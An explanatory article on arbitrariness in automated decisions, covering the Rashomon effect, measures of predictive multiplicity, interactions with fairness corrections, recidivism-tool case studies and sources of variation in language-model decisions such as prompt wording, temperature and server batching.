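# Arbitrariness in AI Decisions: Predictive Multiplicity, Algorithmic Monoculture and Systemic Rejection

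## What makes an automated decision arbitrary

Banks, employers, universities and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a place on a course or a treatment. Much of the debate about these models concerns bias, meaning systematic disadvantage to a group such as women or an ethnic minority. Arbitrariness is a different problem, because a decision about one person can depend on an accident of how developers built the model, even if the model treats groups evenly.

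A bank's model may reject a loan applicant even though the bank could have built a second model from the same records that would predict repayment just as accurately and accept her. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask how the bank could then justify the rejection. It can't appeal to accuracy, since the second model is equally accurate. It can point to items in her credit history that lowered her score, but the second model would have accepted her on the same history.

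### From a person's record to a decision

A lender that wants to automate its decisions starts with data on past borrowers. For each borrower, it has a set of *features* (income, missed payments, length of credit history) and a *label*, which records whether the borrower defaulted. FICO, the main credit-scoring company in the United States, released data of this kind for a competition, with 23 features for each person. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses this dataset as its running example.

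The developer first picks a *model class*, a general form such as a weighted sum or a decision tree. *Training* then searches that class for the model whose outputs best match the labels. A model can match its training cases too closely and do badly on new ones, which is called *overfitting*. To check for this, developers hold some cases back from training and test the finished model on them.

For a new applicant, the model produces a *score*. In one model that Rudin and colleagues fitted to the FICO data, each of 11 features contributes points, and the total corresponds to an estimated risk of default. A *threshold* turns the score into a decision. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant with an estimated risk of 0.48 gets the loan and one with 0.52 does not, so a small difference between two models' estimates can reverse the decision.

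The *error rate* is the share of held-back cases that the model gets wrong, and *accuracy* is the share it gets right. The 11-feature model is right about 72% of the time, but its error rate doesn't show which people it gets wrong. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that as long as a model makes errors, another model can in principle make the same number of errors about different people.

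### The Rashomon effect

Many models can predict about equally well on the same data but differ in other ways. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this the *Rashomon effect* in *Statistical Modeling*, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident.

Breiman's simplest example is a search for the best equation with five variables when 30 are available. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. The analyst usually keeps the equation that fits best, but many others generally come within 1% of its fit and can use almost entirely different variables. Breiman found the same thing in other kinds of models. Dropping a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points produced 32 distinct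 solutions with about equal error.

The *Rashomon set* collects these models. It contains every model in a given class whose error lies within a chosen tolerance of the best one:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the model class, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model in the class, and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.01, a model belongs to the set if its error rate is at most one percentage point above the best. The analyst chooses both F and ε, so any reference to a dataset's Rashomon set must state them. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, would also require the models to match on every measure the developer cares about, which might include fairness or robustness as well as accuracy. For most model classes no one can list the whole set, so researchers usually sample it by training many models and keeping those within the tolerance.

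Ordinary tools can easily produce the effect. Rudin and colleagues trained seven types of model on the FICO data. Their test accuracies ranged from about 70% to 74%, and six of the seven were within two percentage points of each other. The models relied on different information. Scrambling the data on the share of available credit that each person had used raised the loss of a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) by 23%, but had no effect on the most accurate of the seven models.

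Two models can rely on different features and still give everyone the same outcome. Black and colleagues cite two credit-scoring models that agree on every case, although the explanation for one points to gender and the explanation for the other to income and tax payments. The rejected applicant's problem is *predictive multiplicity*, which occurs when models in the Rashomon set give conflicting predictions for the same person. Two common measures of it are ambiguity and discrepancy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one other model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions could change by switching to a single other model in the set.

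### Where rival models come from

For every choice a developer makes in building a model, a different choice would often have produced a model that is just as good. Some of these choices, such as the *random seed*, involve hardly any judgment. The seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In a neural network, it can fix the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and which parts of the network a technique called dropout switches off at each step.

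Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the effects of starting weights, data order and dropout. For each setting, they trained 100 networks that differed in only one of these sources and another 100 that differed in all three. On three tabular datasets, starting weights caused the most disagreement. They also produced the smallest Rashomon sets in most cases, because accuracy varied more between networks and fewer came close to the best. Changes in data order or dropout gave larger sets whose members mostly agreed. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how many people would get a different outcome from a different model. On two image datasets, the effects of the three sources differed much less. None of the five tasks involved decisions about people (they included recognizing spoken letters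 and photographs of clothing), so the ranking of causes may not carry over to lending.

The *training sample* is another accident. A bank's records cover the people who happened to apply in certain years, and a different batch would have given a different model. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested the effect of this on artificial data in which half the cases were true coin flips, so good models should split evenly on them. They trained 10,000 decision trees on one fixed sample, varying only the seed and the settings, and the trees behaved much alike even on the coin-flip cases. Just 200 trees, each trained on its own random redraw of the sample, came far closer to an even split. The pattern held for census data on employment. The study accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, a generous tolerance that inflates the amount of disagreement, but the comparison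 still holds because the tolerance was the same for every method. An audit that only changes the seed can therefore badly understate how much models disagree, at least for decision trees.

Even with the same people in the sample, the *labels* might have been different. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying is recorded as either having repaid or not. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, treat the recorded outcomes as one random draw. In their small illustration, three draws of the labels for the same points gave three different dividing lines, and four of the points changed sides. They expect predictions to move most for people whose true probability is near one half and for people with few similar cases around them. Their idea of a rival model is looser than the Rashomon set. Models from different draws may differ in measured accuracy, but they come from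 the same procedure, so if that procedure justified the bank in using one of them, it would have justified using another. No bank can check directly how different outcomes would have changed its model, because it cannot make the same loan to the same person again.

*Features* and *model class* are more deliberate choices, and the FICO results show that accuracy may do little to settle them. The last choice is the *target*, the outcome that the model predicts. A lender predicting default, for example, must decide how many months of missed payments count as one. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) studied data from a health system that had to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The health system could predict patients' future costs or, more directly, their health. The paper found that the choice among reasonable targets can change more outcomes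 than the choice among near-best models of a single target.

Researchers disagree about whether the choice of target counts as multiplicity. Black and colleagues exclude it because they hold that a model with a new target performs a new task, so its accuracy is no longer comparable. Watson-Daniels and colleagues reply that the real task is to allocate a scarce benefit, and that models with different targets can do this equally well. The narrower view is mathematically simpler, but the wider one seems right from the applicant's position, since a definition of default that nobody thought hard about can lead to her being denied a loan, just as a random seed can.

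### Why noisy outcomes leave room for more rivals

Noise here means the part of the outcome that the features cannot predict. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on whether they find work, and no file compiled at release contains that information. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that such noise is a cause of the Rashomon effect.

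Random label noise can enlarge the Rashomon set partly because it narrows the gaps between models' error rates. Suppose each label is flipped at random with probability ρ, where ρ is below one half. A model's error rate then changes from e to e(1 − 2ρ) + ρ, because each flip turns a right prediction into a wrong one or the reverse. If ρ is 20%, two models with error rates of 10% and 14% now have error rates of 26% and 28.4%. The gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so with a tolerance of 3 points the second model moves from outside the Rashomon set to inside it.

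Semenova and colleagues add a longer route, which runs through the developer's behaviour:

1. Label noise raises the variance of a model's loss. In the example above, the variance for the better model goes from 0.09 to about 0.19.
2. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new data.
3. The developer notices the overfitting and switches to a simpler model class.
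4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of all the models comes close to the best.

Semenova and colleagues proved the last step for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it on 19 datasets. However, a larger fraction of a smaller class need not mean more models, and the results of Apicella and colleagues suggest that the size of a set is not a reliable guide to how much its models disagree. More relevant to individuals, Semenova and colleagues also found that the average difference between the sets of predictions available within the Rashomon set tends to grow with label noise. Labels in lending, bail and health care are all noisy, and a wrong decision in these areas does a person great harm.

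Black and colleagues prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, provided the cases are more predictable than coin flips. Better models would therefore eliminate the problem in the limit, but real models are a long way from it. Developers also tend to gain accuracy by using more complex models, which are more sensitive to the seed and the sample, so a gain in accuracy can come with more disagreement about individuals.

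### Senses of "arbitrary"

People who call a decision arbitrary may mean different things. One complaint is that the applicant could not predict what would count, and so could not plan. Another is that no rule constrained whoever made the decision. This second complaint hardly fits a conventional credit model, which is a complicated rule that always gives the same output for the same input.

A third complaint is that the decision lacked a good reason. This is a complaint about arbitrariness only if a good reason means one that serves the decider. Requiring the reason to serve the public or the applicant assumes that the lender has a duty to serve them, and a lender that breaches such a duty does wrong by neglecting their interests, whether or not it acted arbitrarily. In this narrower sense, a decision is arbitrary when the procedure behind it is poorly suited to the decider's own aims, judged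 on the available evidence and across all cases. A single mistaken rejection does not show this, because every procedure makes some mistakes.

By that standard, the loan applicant's rejection was not arbitrary, because the model that rejected her serves the bank as well as the other model would. Researchers who study multiplicity locate the arbitrariness one step earlier, in the selection of the model, because the bank has a reason to use an accurate model but no reason to use this one instead of the other. Black and colleagues call a selection arbitrary when nobody considered it, and perhaps nobody knew there was anything to select. A seed that a developer never thought about is one example. They call a choice *random*, rather than arbitrary, when someone deliberately leaves it to chance, such as a lottery for public housing among equally needy families.

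### Why a test for bias cannot find it

Standard tests for bias compare how often a model approves members of each group, or how often it makes mistakes about them. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) uses a diagram to show why such a comparison can miss arbitrariness. In a small numerical example of the same point, groups A and B each have ten applicants, six of whom would repay.

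| Applicants | Would repay? | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | Yes | Reject | Approve |
| A3, A4, B3, B4 | Yes | Approve | Reject |
| A5, A6, B5, B6 | Yes | Approve | Approve |
| A7–A10, B7–B10 | No | Reject | Reject |

Each model approves four applicants in each group and wrongly rejects two. Every rate an auditor might compute is the same for both groups and both models. Yet eight of the 20 applicants, all creditworthy, are approved by one model and rejected by the other. This difference cannot be seen in any group statistic, because swapping A1 for A3 leaves all the totals unchanged.

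Conversely, if both models made the same mistakes, mostly in group B, they would be biased, but there would be no multiplicity between them.

Long and colleagues prove that if each model may err on a share ε of cases, there exist m models with perfectly equal accuracy across groups that give conflicting predictions to as much as mε of the population, up to everyone. With a 20% error rate, five models are enough to give everyone conflicting predictions. The proof shows only that such models can exist and places no limit on the kind of model, so it does not show that ordinary training comes close to the worst case.

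Their experiment is more worrying. They trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) to predict students' performance, changing only the seed, and each student's prediction was mostly the same across forests. Then they applied a standard method for reducing the gap in error rates between groups. The gap narrowed with a small loss of accuracy. Predictions for roughly half the students stayed consistent across seeds, but for 20% the prediction was now comparable to a coin flip. A fairness requirement can have this effect because it may rule out a single best model and leave several second-best ones. In one of their examples, one threshold is best until the requirement excludes it, and then two different thresholds tie. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) similarly finds that, with the same bias-reduction method, whether the correction affects a given person can depend on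 the training run.

### Too much variation and too little

The problems so far come from differences between models, but problems can also arise when many decision-makers use the same one. A *foundation model* is a large pretrained model that many organizations adapt to their own tasks. *Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Under monoculture, if one lender wrongly rejects an applicant, every other lender may reject her too.

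These complaints seem to conflict, since multiplicity means too much variation between models and monoculture too little. Black and colleagues count multiplicity as a natural protection against monoculture, because lenders who all maximize accuracy may still end up with different models, and a person rejected by one can try another. They also discuss the philosophers Creel and Hellman, who hold that arbitrariness becomes a problem only when a monoculture causes someone to be rejected everywhere.

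The same development process can produce both conditions. Ganesh and colleagues, who reviewed 80 papers on multiplicity, sort developers' choices into intentional ones, made with an understanding of their effects, conventional ones, made from habit or convenience, and arbitrary ones, such as the random seed. Arbitrary choices make models differ, while conventional choices, such as adopting a popular architecture or pretrained model, make different developers' models more alike. If every lender buys its model from one supplier, that supplier's arbitrary choice of seed can lead every lender to reject an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted.

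## Counting the people whose outcome depends on which model was chosen

Two models that disagree about eight of 20 applicants are easy to compare by hand. But a real Rashomon set can contain infinitely many models, and there is more than one way to measure how much they disagree. Each measure suits a different question, so the same data can look very arbitrary on one measure and almost harmless on another.

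| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | How many people would get a different outcome from at least one other good model? |
| Discrepancy | How many outcomes could change if one other good model replaced the deployed one? |
| Rashomon Capacity | How far apart can good models' scores for this person be? |
| Self-consistency | If the developer trained two models, how likely would they be to agree about this person? |

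### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced the first two measures. Both compare other models with a *baseline*, the model that the developer would normally deploy. Here the baseline is f*, the most accurate model in the class. For n people with records x₁ to xₙ:

Ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{f in R(ε)} 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f*(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy = max_{f in R(ε)} (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f*(xᵢ)]

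The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two models disagree about person i and 0 if they agree. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. Ambiguity takes the maximum separately for each person, so each disagreement can come from a different model. Discrepancy takes the maximum once, over the whole sum, so all the disagreements must come from a single model. Discrepancy can therefore never be larger than ambiguity.

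Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 people, split into four groups of 25 by two yes-or-no features. The models are linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and predict "yes" if the total passes a threshold.

| Features (25 people each) | True outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| Second only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes |
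| First only | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| Both | No | Yes (wrong) | No | No | No |

No linear classifier can get all four groups right, because the true outcome is "yes" for people with exactly one of the features. The best it can do is get one group of 25 people wrong, and there are four ways to do that. Any two of these four models differ on 50 people, the 25 that one gets wrong and the 25 that the other gets wrong, so discrepancy is 50%. If model A is the baseline, D disagrees with it about the first group, C about the second, B about the third, and all three about the fourth. Everyone would get a different prediction from at least one equally accurate model, so ambiguity is 100%.

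Marx and colleagues also prove an upper limit on discrepancy:

Discrepancy ≤ 2L(f*) + ε

If the outcome is yes or no, two models that disagree about a person cannot both be right. The share of people they disagree about is therefore at most the sum of their error rates. The baseline's error rate is L(f*) and the rival's is at most L(f*) + ε, so the limit is 2L(f*) + ε. In the example, L(f*) is 25% and ε is zero, so the limit is 50%, which is the share of people the two models disagree about.

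An accurate baseline keeps discrepancy low, but not ambiguity. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) describes a task with 1,000 cases in which each model may get one case wrong. If the model class is flexible enough, it contains, for every case, a model that errs only on that case. Against a perfect baseline, ambiguity is then 100% while discrepancy is 0.1%.

### Searching for the model that conflicts most

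A developer could train many models and count the conflicts, but the most conflicting model may not be among them. Marx and colleagues search for it directly with *integer programming*, a method for finding the best solution to a problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. To compute discrepancy:

1. The unknowns are the weights of a new linear classifier and, for each person, a variable that is 1 if the new classifier agrees with the baseline and 0 if it doesn't.
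2. Constraints tie each variable to the classifier's prediction for that person and keep the classifier's error within the tolerance.
3. A solver looks for the weights that make the number of agreements as small as possible. It divides the possibilities into branches and discards any branch that cannot improve on the best solution so far.
4. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no linear classifier in the Rashomon set conflicts more with the baseline. If it runs out of time, it still gives an upper and a lower limit.

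Measuring ambiguity requires a separate search for each person. The solver finds the most accurate classifier that reverses that person's prediction, and the person counts as ambiguous if the classifier's error is within the tolerance.

Marx and colleagues applied the method to eight datasets from American criminal justice. The best known covers people whom courts had assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The study did not test COMPAS itself but trained new models to predict rearrest from the same records. The baseline model was wrong about 32.7% of the training cases. Among the models whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher, one gave about 17% of people a different prediction from the baseline's. For 44% of people, at least one of these models would have changed the prediction.

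The formula's upper limit on discrepancy was 66%, far above what the most conflicting model reached. That model still used the records quite differently from the baseline. A misdemeanour charge lowered its score about as much as being 46 or older did, but made almost no difference in the baseline.

The court could not justify rejecting the rival as less accurate, because there were too few held-back cases to show which model is better. The rival's error on these cases was 34.5%, against 33.4% for the baseline. But there were only about 1,100 cases, and the two models disagreed on 15% of them, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points. For one person whom the baseline predicted would be rearrested, the search also found a classifier that made the opposite prediction, though it had the same training and test error as the baseline and agreed with it about almost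 everyone else.

Across the eight datasets, ambiguity at the same tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%, so a figure from one task is a poor guide to another. The estimate also depends on how the models are found. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings to the COMPAS data, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. An audit that samples models this way can show that multiplicity exists but cannot rule it out.

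A second criterion may not settle the choice either. Marx and colleagues tried to break the tie on COMPAS by looking for the smallest gap in accuracy between African Americans and other groups, and 102 models were still within 1% of the best on that criterion.

### When the output is a risk score

Many decisions depend on the exact score as well as on which side of a threshold it falls. A lender may use the score to set an interest rate. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) describes two constructed models that perform almost equally well and make the same yes-or-no prediction for each of 400 artificial cases. For one case, the first model estimates a risk of 9.3% and the second 40%. Ambiguity and discrepancy, as defined so far, would both be zero because the yes-or-no predictions all match.

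Hsu and Calmon point out that counting yes-or-no conflicts can also exaggerate how much models disagree, because two nearly equal scores may fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore let the analyst choose how large a change in a score counts as a conflict. Ambiguity becomes the share of people whose score at least one good model would move by that amount or more, and discrepancy becomes the largest share whose scores a single good model would move that far. They also compute each person's *viable prediction range*, which runs from the lowest to the highest score that any good model gives the person. With a tolerance of 1% and a conflict defined as a change of at least 20 percentage points, they found:

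| Prediction task | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest (COMPAS data) | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnoea | 95.8% | 1.2% |

The tolerance here applies to the loss that the developer minimizes in training, not to the error rate, so the COMPAS figures aren't directly comparable with the 44% and 17% above. For almost every apnoea patient, some good model would move the score by 20 points, but no single replacement would do this to more than about one patient in 80. The first figure is relevant to a patient who wants to know whether her score could have been very different, and the second to a hospital about to update its model.

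Ambiguity can also differ between groups. In the rearrest task it was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanics. Marx and colleagues had found a different pattern for yes-or-no predictions of violent rearrest, with 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. The two studies predict different outcomes and define a conflict differently, so they do not show that one group always has higher ambiguity.

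Members of small groups may be especially likely to have outcomes that depend on which model was chosen. In simulations by Watson-Daniels and colleagues, a minority whose features followed a different pattern from the majority's had much higher ambiguity when the majority outnumbered it ten to one. This is probably because mistakes about a small group add little to the total error, so models with very different predictions for its members can all count as good. Ambiguity was also higher for unusual cases near the decision boundary and lower for those far from it.

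Hsu and Calmon measure the spread of scores for one person without choosing a cut-off for conflict. *Rashomon Capacity* is defined as:

Rashomon Capacity(x) = 2^C(x), where C(x) = max_P min_q E_{f~P} [ KL(f(x) ‖ q) ]

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that model f assigns to the possible outcomes for person x. P is a set of weights on the models in the Rashomon set, and q is a central list of probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, calculated here with base-2 logarithms. For any given weights, q is the list that is closest on average to the models' outputs. The weights are then set to make this average distance as large as possible.

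The capacity is 1 if all models give the person the same probabilities. It equals the number of possible outcomes if, for each outcome, some good model gives it a probability of 1. With two outcomes, if two models give "yes" probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, the capacity is about 1.0002. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, it is still only about 1.44, despite the large gap. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the values can seem small, so the measure is better for ranking people by how much their scores vary between models than for explaining the problem to an applicant.

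They also prove that the full spread for a person can be found with no more models than there are possible outcomes, so two models are enough for a yes-or-no outcome. The developer can therefore start from a trained network and adjust its weights to push one person's score as high as the tolerance allows, then as low as it allows. In their experiments, this method revealed more disagreement than training 100 networks from different random starts. It can still miss some disagreement, so the results are minimum estimates.

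### How likely two models are to agree

Ambiguity counts a person the same way whether one good model in a million would decide her case differently or good models split evenly on it. She has a much better claim that her outcome was a matter of luck if the models split evenly. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that separates the two cases.

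*Self-consistency* is the probability that two models from the same training process give a person the same prediction. To estimate it, Cooper and colleagues draw many new training samples at random from the original one, train a model on each, and compare the models' predictions. If B₀ models predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", with B models in total:

Self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Suppose seven of ten models accept an applicant and three reject her. The ten models form 45 pairs. The seven that accept her form 21 agreeing pairs and the three that reject her form 3, so her self-consistency is 24/45, or 0.53. The formula gives the same result, 1 − 42/90 = 0.53.

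With many models, self-consistency runs from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. A value of 0.7 corresponds to a split of about 82 to 18, not 70 to 30, and 0.9 corresponds to about 95 to 5. In the example with 1,000 cases, where each of 1,000 models errs on a different case, ambiguity is 100% but everyone's self-consistency is 0.998.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on resampled COMPAS data. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had one of about 0.5, which means their predictions were effectively coin flips. Ordinary retraining therefore produces arbitrariness on this dataset, even without a search for unusual models. On an older census income dataset, by contrast, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9.

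Differences between groups also depend on the measure. Self-consistency on COMPAS was almost identical for white and non-white people, despite the large ethnic differences in ambiguity. Cooper and colleagues used a different type of model and broader groups, which may explain part of the difference. In the census data, predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

Self-consistency depends on the training process. Cooper and colleagues do not require each model to perform nearly as well as the best one, so some of the disagreement may come from models that a careful developer would have rejected. Self-consistency also ignores the true outcome, so an applicant's self-consistency is 1 even if every model makes the same mistake about her.

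### How fairness constraints can add arbitrariness

In their experiment on students' performance, Long and colleagues found that correcting a gap between groups can make individual predictions less stable. They repeated the test with 50,000 records from Brazil's college entrance exam, using models that predicted whether a student's humanities score would be high or low.

The fairness measure was the average of two gaps between racial groups, one in the rate of correct "high" predictions and one in the rate of mistaken ones. Bias-reduction methods cut this average from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Long and colleagues also measured how much each student's score varied between models trained with different seeds. Two of the methods made scores vary less for the more stable half of the students and much more for the other half.

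Some of that increase may come from the way it was measured. Long and colleagues observed that corrected models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1. A student whose scores varied between 0.48 and 0.52 before the correction had an unstable outcome, but the spread of her scores was tiny. If some corrected models give her 0 and others 1, the spread becomes large, although her decision may be no less stable than before. To separate a wider spread of scores from less stable decisions, an auditor would have to compare the final decisions before and after the correction.

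Weakening a fairness constraint may not reduce arbitrariness. On data about American high-school students, models with a mild constraint had about the same spread of scores as models with a strict one, and both differed from the uncorrected models. The choice of method mattered more. A third method produced models that agreed on 90% of the Brazilian students, so fairness constraints don't have to cause high arbitrariness.

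The gap between groups that prompts the correction can be partly an accident of training. Cooper and colleagues found that models trained on the same task could differ widely in their error rates for each group. Across many logistic regressions on COMPAS, the average rate of false predictions of reoffending was 14.7% for non-white people and 12.6% for white people, a much smaller gap than studies of single models often report. On most of the datasets they tested, average error rates were close to equal across groups. In the census data, however, the rates at which models missed people with high incomes differed by 6.3 percentage points between men and women. A developer should therefore retrain the model several times before correcting a gap, to see whether it persists. Otherwise the correction may fix a gap that another training run would not have produced, and make some people's outcomes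 less stable in the process.

### A case with much less disagreement

COMPAS has dominated this research, and it may be an unusually bad case. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they trained linear scoring systems with whole-number weights as possible replacements for RisCanvi's model. They required that a worse record never lower the predicted risk, and also searched for models with small differences in error rates between groups.

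They first worked out how bad disagreement could be. If r out of K models are wrong about a person, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a fixed average error rate, the number of disagreeing pairs is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over everyone. This gives a lower limit:

Average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

Here μ is K times the average error rate, which is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. For ten models with an error rate of 30%, μ is 3 and δ is 0, so the limit is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. In that worst case, everyone faces the same 7 to 3 split as the applicant above. If all ten models were wrong about the same 30% of people, average self-consistency would be 1. The same error rates are therefore compatible with almost the whole range of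 average self-consistency, and where a set of models falls in that range depends only on how much their mistakes overlap.

In the Catalan data the mistakes overlapped heavily. Singh and Castillo collected 78 models, using a tolerance of 1%, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time. The models from which the search started were wrong about roughly 35% of these people, and the lowest possible average agreement between pairs of 78 models with that error rate would be about 54%. The models' weights varied a great deal, so the search was not just finding the same model repeatedly. The disagreements mostly concerned people with scores close to the threshold.

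Singh and Castillo conclude that multiplicity may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests. Their results support this for average agreement, but part of the contrast with COMPAS comes from the choice of measure. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people, so ambiguity, the share whose prediction depends on which of these models is chosen, was just over 30%. That is not far below the 44% that Marx and colleagues found on COMPAS with a search designed to find conflicts. A similar search in Catalonia could raise this figure but not lower it, provided it covered the same kind of models.

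Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements helped keep disagreement low, because models that must respect the direction of each risk factor and treat groups similarly have less room to differ. This seems to conflict with Long and colleagues' finding that fairness corrections increase arbitrariness, but the procedures were quite different. Long and colleagues corrected each model separately after ordinary training, whereas Singh and Castillo built fairness into the search and combined it with limits on the weights. Neither study shows what the fairness requirement alone would have done in the other's setting.

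The 91% figure also describes only the models that this search produced. A person who gets the same prediction from all 78 models might still get a different one from another model that meets the same requirements. To rule that out, researchers would have to run a separate search for each person, which Singh and Castillo leave to future work.

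## How prompts and fine-tuning change a language model's decisions

Unlike a conventional credit model, a *language model* can reverse its decision about a record without being retrained. Language models are foundation models that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. To use one for lending, a bank writes a *prompt* containing the applicant's record and instructions for judging it, and the model generates its answer token by token. The bank may also *fine-tune* the model by training it further on examples of the task.

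This way of working adds several sources of variation:

| What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Wording or order of the prompt | The model and the facts of the case |
| Random sampling of the output | The model and the whole prompt |
| Rounding in the computation | The model, the prompt and the sampling settings |
| Fine-tuning seed | The original model, the training examples and the prompt |
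| Model version | The prompt and the bank's own settings |

A bank may not notice when a supplier replaces the model behind an online service without announcing it, so it has no reason to recheck its decisions. Banks may also update models that they fine-tuned themselves, for example to delete a customer's data at her request. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) warn that such updates could contradict predictions already issued, though they did not measure how often this happens.

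### Why a temperature of zero is not enough

At each step, the model gives every possible token a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the *temperature*. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A lower temperature moves probability towards the most likely token, and at zero the software always picks that token.

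Suppose a bank has a language model answer "approve" or "reject" to a loan application, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "approve" a probability of 52%. Two runs on the same application would agree only about half the time. At a temperature of 0.1 the model would approve the applicant in 69% of runs, and at zero it would always approve her. But if listing her debts before her income lowered the probability from 52% to 49%, the model would always reject her at zero. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answer to each prompt repeatable, but it gives the bank no reason to prefer one prompt to the other.

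Setting the temperature to zero also hides how close the decision was, because an auditor who repeats the prompt sees the same answer again. At a temperature of 1, a second run might have exposed the near-tie. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models moderate slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, ran each item three times. A model's explanations from different runs scored above 0.95 out of 1 for textual similarity, and three of the models repeated themselves almost exactly. Such agreement between runs is little evidence of how a model would respond to a reworded prompt.

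Even at temperature zero, the output can vary slightly because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that such differences can change the chosen token when the leading probabilities are close, which also changes the text that every later token builds on.

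The order of additions can depend on how busy the server is, so an applicant's answer could depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes work by the company Thinking Machines Lab that traced much of the variation to changes in the batch. The company rewrote the computations so that batch size no longer affected the results. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 repeated runs of one model then gave identical output, but the system's throughput fell by about 61.5%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cautions that a temperature of zero, a fixed seed and a batch of one do not always guarantee identical results. Exact repeatability is still mainly an engineering problem, and solving it would not make the bank's choice of prompt any less arbitrary.

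### Equivalent prompts, different answers

*Prompt multiplicity* occurs when a model answers the same question differently under prompts that give it similar overall accuracy. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured it for 16 openly available models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on the set, they shuffled the answer options, shuffled the worked examples in the prompt, or paraphrased the question. They counted the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

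Their version of ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two prompts produce different answers, without a baseline prompt. They also computed self-consistency by comparing pairs of prompts instead of pairs of models.

On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat was right about 35% of the time however the options were ordered, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. Yet its answer depended on the order for 60.5% of the questions (its "ambiguity"). Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy but an ambiguity of 31%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the largest model in each of the six families had an ambiguity between 17% and 23%. Accuracy stayed stable because reordering the options produced about as many new correct answers as new mistakes.

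Consistent answers can still be wrong. One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different answers when the order of the options changed, while Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. An ordinary benchmark counts both models as wrong. A doctor who reordered the options and asked again might notice the first model's uncertainty, but the second model's repeated answer could make the doctor more confident in a wrong answer.

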